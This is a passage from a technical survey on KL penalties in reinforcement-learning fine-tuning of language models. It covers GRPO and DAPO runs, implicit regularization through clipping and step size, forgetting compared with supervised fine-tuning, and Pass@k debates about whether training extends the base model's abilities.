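Zhang, Liu and colleagues report larger benefits. They trained Qwen3-4B with four versions of their method, two with a forward KL and two with a reverse KL. After 400 steps, the four models scored between 47.0% and 52.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 44.7% for DAPO. On AIME 2024, three beat DAPO's 54.4%, but the version with the best AIME 2025 score reached only 45.4%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrected weight, because DAPO has no KL term to correct and the new method also periodically replaces its reference with a recent policy.

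Shah and colleagues tested how the uncorrected penalties behave when the responses are much older. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where the level is roughly how many updates the sampling policy can lag behind. Training without a KL term became unstable. At β = 0.005, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable, while the other two combinations did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

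None of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient with old samples, so the runs show that a penalty can stabilize training without optimizing the regularized value. This benefit is separate from the theory's reasons for the objective. The runs also qualify the result from the program-prediction task, since a penalty that lowers accuracy with fresh samples may keep a run with old ones from failing.

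*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) avoids importance weights by using the policy that generated the data as the reference. Under the closed-form solution, β log(π/π_old) should then equal the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the method fits this equation by least squares. Old samples remain valid because the equation must hold for every response, whichever policy produced it. But this changes the objective, because the penalty no longer measures distance from the starting model.

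### What a comparison with and without KL can show

If a run without a KL term scores higher than one with GRPO's usual penalty, that penalty lowered accuracy at that β and with samples of that age. This result helps an engineer choose between the two recipes, but it is weaker evidence about the regularized objective, which neither run optimized. The bias probably matters little when the policy stays near the reference, as in Tang and Munos's mathematics runs. It matters more in long runs with a penalty strong enough to have an effect.

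The implementation also affects explanations of why a penalty failed. Some papers attribute a loss of variety to the reverse KL, because answers that the policy has dropped add nothing to it. If the experiment used k3 in the loss, its penalty was closer to a forward KL, and the loss of variety needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is that the policy rarely samples the answers that supply the forward KL's corrective gradient.

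A more direct test would measure the regularized value of both policies after training. On fresh responses from each policy, k1 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence whatever penalty the run used, so the average of r − βk1 estimates J_β. By the identity for regularized regret, the difference between the two policies' values is β times the difference in their divergences from π*, so the policy with the higher value is closer to π*, and we can identify it without computing π*. The run without a penalty could still have the higher value, just as always answering B has a higher regularized value at β = 0.1 than the target policy under GRPO's penalty.

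## Regularization by the update rule when the KL term is gone

A run without a KL term can still end near the regularized optimum, because other parts of training also limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the gradient of tokens whose probability has already changed a lot, and small learning rates keep each update small. The model learns only from responses it already produces, and training stops after a limited number of steps. On this view, the policy stays constrained without the penalty. *DAPO* drops the penalty for nearly the opposite reason, that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point. In one idealized case, however, training with no reference penalty solves the reference-penalized problem exactly.

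### Small steps that add up to a reference penalty

Suppose each update finds the policy that maximizes

E_π[r] − β′ KL(π‖π_t),

where π_t is the current policy and β′ controls how small the step is. These are the exact updates that Qu and colleagues analyze. Each one multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β′), so after T steps from π_ref

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(T r(y)/β′),

which is the optimal policy for the original objective with β = β′/T.

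The table follows the prompt with three answers when β′ = 10.

| Steps | Equivalent β | Correct answers | KL from the reference | Sum of the KLs of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.045 |

Stopping early therefore amounts to choosing a larger β, and training longer lowers β towards zero. This fits the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. If the step size varies, 1/β is the sum of 1/β′ over all steps, so a learning-rate schedule is also a schedule for β.

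Resetting the reference has the same effect in larger steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 rounds at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.00004 if each round reached its optimum. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines DAPO's clipping with a KL penalty and periodic resets to keep long runs stable. In the idealized case, the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets, but the total distance can keep growing.

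The same algebra shows when a fixed reference penalty would begin to matter. Add −β KL(π‖π_ref) to the objective of every step. After T steps, the exponent on the reward is no longer T/β′ but

(1/β) [ 1 − (β′/(β + β′))^T ].

With β′ = 10 and β = 0.001, a hundred steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^9.95 with the KL penalty and by e^10 without it. The penalty makes a large difference only after about β′/β steps, here 10,000. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that adding GRPO's KL term had no noticeable effect on success during training, which is consistent with this calculation.

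### What clipping and small learning rates limit

Limiting each step only weakly limits the whole run, as the last two columns of the table show. The hundred single-step divergences add up to 0.045 nats, but the policy ends 2.30 nats from where it began. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small displacement, so many small steps in one direction produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of the single-step divergences.

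*The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that a sufficiently small policy-gradient step keeps the new policy close in KL to the previous one, and calls this an implicit KL leash. Because each step is measured from the previous policy, movement can still accumulate over many steps. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) bounds this accumulated movement. If no probability changes by more than a fraction ε in a step, the total variation distance between the first and last policies is at most εn/2 after n steps. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so with ε = 0.2 the bound no longer constrains the policy after ten steps.

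Clipping does not guarantee the assumption behind that bound, because gradients from other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability through the shared weights. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) measured how far the policy moved per iteration on four simulated control tasks. The older algorithm TRPO, which enforces a hard limit, stayed at about 0.01 nats, whereas PPO with clipping averaged more than 0.04 nats in most of the tasks. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that clipping never becomes active when the learning rate is small enough. In that case, only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves.

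### How ordinary policy gradient departs from the exact case

The exact update multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 9 to 1. Ordinary policy gradient raises the more common answer's score faster, so the ratio grows, and for this prompt the policy's limit can be calculated exactly. Each answer's weight is the exponential of its score and starts at its reference probability. The scores of correct answers rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the reciprocals of B's and C's weights fall at the same rate. B's reciprocal starts at 11.1 and C's at 100, so as B's approaches zero, C's approaches 88.9. However long training lasts, C's weight grows by at most an eighth, while B's grows without limit and the policy converges to always answering B.

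Exact reweighting preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so the abstract of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is too strong in describing such collapse as independent of the optimization algorithm. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that the same drift occurs in a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only their weights. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger starting weight keeps growing relative to the other. The two may behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, so the starting weights can determine how the model generalizes.

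Measuring KL would barely reveal this drift. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that, among policies with a given success rate, the one closest to the base model keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones. The paper uses the forward KL, but the same decomposition holds for the reverse. In the three-answer example, the closest policy with a 99% success rate is 2.22 nats from the base model. Policy gradient reaches the same success rate at 2.31 nats, only about 4% more, but it nearly eliminates C, one of the two correct answers, whose share of correct answers falls from 10% to 0.4%.

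Three other features of real training break the equivalence. One is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which changes the step size from prompt to prompt. In the analysis by Qu and colleagues, this standard deviation serves as β′. It is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and 0.1 when one in a hundred is, so steps on the harder prompt are five times as large. Even if training followed the exact path on every prompt, it would stop at different values of β for different prompts.

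Sampling makes the drift partly random. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so it favors whichever strategy happens to appear more often. A network also uses the same weights for different answers and prompts, so it cannot reweight each answer separately. For these reasons, Cheng and colleagues' proof that a vanishing penalty preserves the original mix of valid strategies does not apply to a run with no penalty.

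### Forgetting without a penalty

The exact equivalence fails, but the trained model may still stay close enough to the starting model to keep its other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this with no KL term in the main experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning on a 0/1 reward with supervised fine-tuning, using dozens of hyperparameter settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement-learning models scored almost the same as before on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with large losses on those benchmarks.

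They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. In a small image-classification problem, where they could train to convergence, the forward KL from the starting model on the new task's inputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

The KL seems to stay small because the model trains on its own samples. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that trained on fixed data with both good and bad examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

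Their theorem goes further than the experiments, concluding that, with 0/1 rewards, policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest in KL to the starting model. The proof treats training as alternating between discarding the wrong answers and fitting the policy to what remains, and it requires each fit to be exact or the errors to have a finite sum. Ordinary gradient steps do not meet this requirement. In the three-answer example, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite. Policy gradient ends at "always B", 2.41 nats from the reference, although another always-correct policy is only 2.30 nats away. Their image experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning does not reach the minimum KL, since supervised training on labels from the KL-minimal distribution forgot even less.

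In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The trade-offs between learning and forgetting were similar, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on a number puzzle, GRPO gained 60.4 points on the puzzle with no average loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and found that supervised training on samples regenerated at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially. But they report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold.

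Both studies trained on one new task at a time. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy across the five tasks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies the probability ratio to whole responses.

| Method | Right after training on each task (%) | At the end of the sequence (%) |
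|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO with KL | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GRPO without KL | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but did not eliminate it. Without the KL penalty, GRPO also lowered the model's average on general benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%. The penalty helped at this model size, but it did not consistently improve final accuracy across the three sizes tested. On-policy sampling therefore slows forgetting compared with supervised training, but this protection weakens as tasks accumulate.

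### The base model's support

If the update rule holds a policy near its start, the trained model should mostly solve problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained and base models using Pass@k. The trained models do better at small k, but the base models overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once within a fixed number of samples. In mathematics, logic, factual questions and code, it finds that RLVR mainly preserves this set and seldom expands it.

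These results support the idea of a leash, but they don't match what exact updates would produce. Exact updates with a 0/1 reward raise the probability of every correct answer at every step, so Pass@k on a training prompt could never fall below the base model's. If the base model overtakes the trained one in Pass@k, training must have made success less likely on some problems. The drift towards common answers, the limits of sampling, and side effects on test problems through shared weights could all cause this.

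*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tracked the change over one training run, taking 320 samples on each of 150 problems. The share of feasible opening moves that appeared in correct solutions rose from 0.18 in the base model to 0.54 at step 50, then fell to 0.25 by step 275. The model solved 91 problems at step 50. At step 275 it solved 58 of those and no others. Stopping early would have kept more variety, as the annealing view predicts, but the decline after step 50 is the opposite of what exact updates would produce.

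Critics object that Pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained models outperformed their base models at every k. Much of the base models' apparent advantage at large k may come from lucky answers, at least in mathematics.

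The size of the advantage also depends on how outputs are sampled. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its trained version on 500 mathematics problems under 24 decoding settings. With up to four attempts per problem, the trained model did better under all 24 settings. The base model matched or beat it under two settings with eight attempts and under 13 with sixteen. With a search over decoding settings and numbers of attempts, the base model could match the trained model's default performance. Training had in part built into the weights what such a search could already get from the base model.

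*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the evidence as sharply divided, since some studies find new solutions after training. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model needs external structure, such as a curriculum of easier problems, before it can learn from reward on such hard ones.

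*Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes a base model's ability to produce complete solutions, at least occasionally, from its mastery of the individual steps. In experiments on synthetic tasks, training on outcomes improved only the checkpoints that already produced some complete solutions, and mastery of the steps was not enough. Supervised examples of how to combine the steps enabled models to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. The limit in these experiments comes from what the model samples, so removing a KL term would not lift it.

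### Runs that failed without a penalty

In some experiments, the update rule did not restrain the policy enough. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to produce sequences of seven to ten binary tokens. Only a fully correct sequence earned a reward, so a random attempt at length 7 had a 1 in 128 chance of success. GRPO drew eight attempts per prompt. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any error at the end of training.

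| Length | GRPO with KL | GRPO without KL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 26.3 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 | over 95 |

Both versions of GRPO used clipping, but the error increased as training went on in the version without the KL term, so clipping alone did not keep training stable.

The models had no earlier checkpoint to stay near, so Kaddour penalized divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, with a weight of 0.04. This penalty is the KL(π‖π_t) term of the exact case. It limits how far the policy moves while it reuses a batch, but not the total distance over the run, so the figures above are not evidence for a penalty towards a fixed reference.

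Another result from the paper suggests that reusing batches causes much of the trouble. With 32 attempts per prompt and sequences of length 8, GRPO ended with an error of 4.3% when it passed over each batch once. If each pass is one gradient step, as the paper's account of the first pass implies, the policy during that pass still equals the one that generated the batch, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the run in effect has no penalty. With the penalty active, the error was 37.6% with two passes per batch and 1.1% with sixteen. This erratic pattern makes it hard to say how much the penalty helps, but GRPO could clearly learn this task without it when the data were fresh. Stale data also destabilized the asynchronous runs that Shah and colleagues trained without a penalty.

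Kaddour's method builds the exact update into the loss. It gives each sampled response a target weight proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its standardized reward, and fits the policy to those weights. The method's error stayed between 6% and 9% at all four lengths. Removing the old probabilities from the target raised the error at length 10 from 7.4% to over 99%.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty toward a frozen reference easily led to collapse, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented it. A penalty that weak can only have affected the path of training. The authors suggest that the particular problems they used may have caused the collapse.

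In Skywork-OR1's test, a weak KL penalty had a large and unwelcome effect. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) states that the coefficient was 0.001 in both stages of training and that KL fell in the second. Much of the first stage's movement away from the reference model may have been random drift in wording that did not affect the reward, which even a weak penalty can reverse. That would not explain why the AIME score also levelled off.
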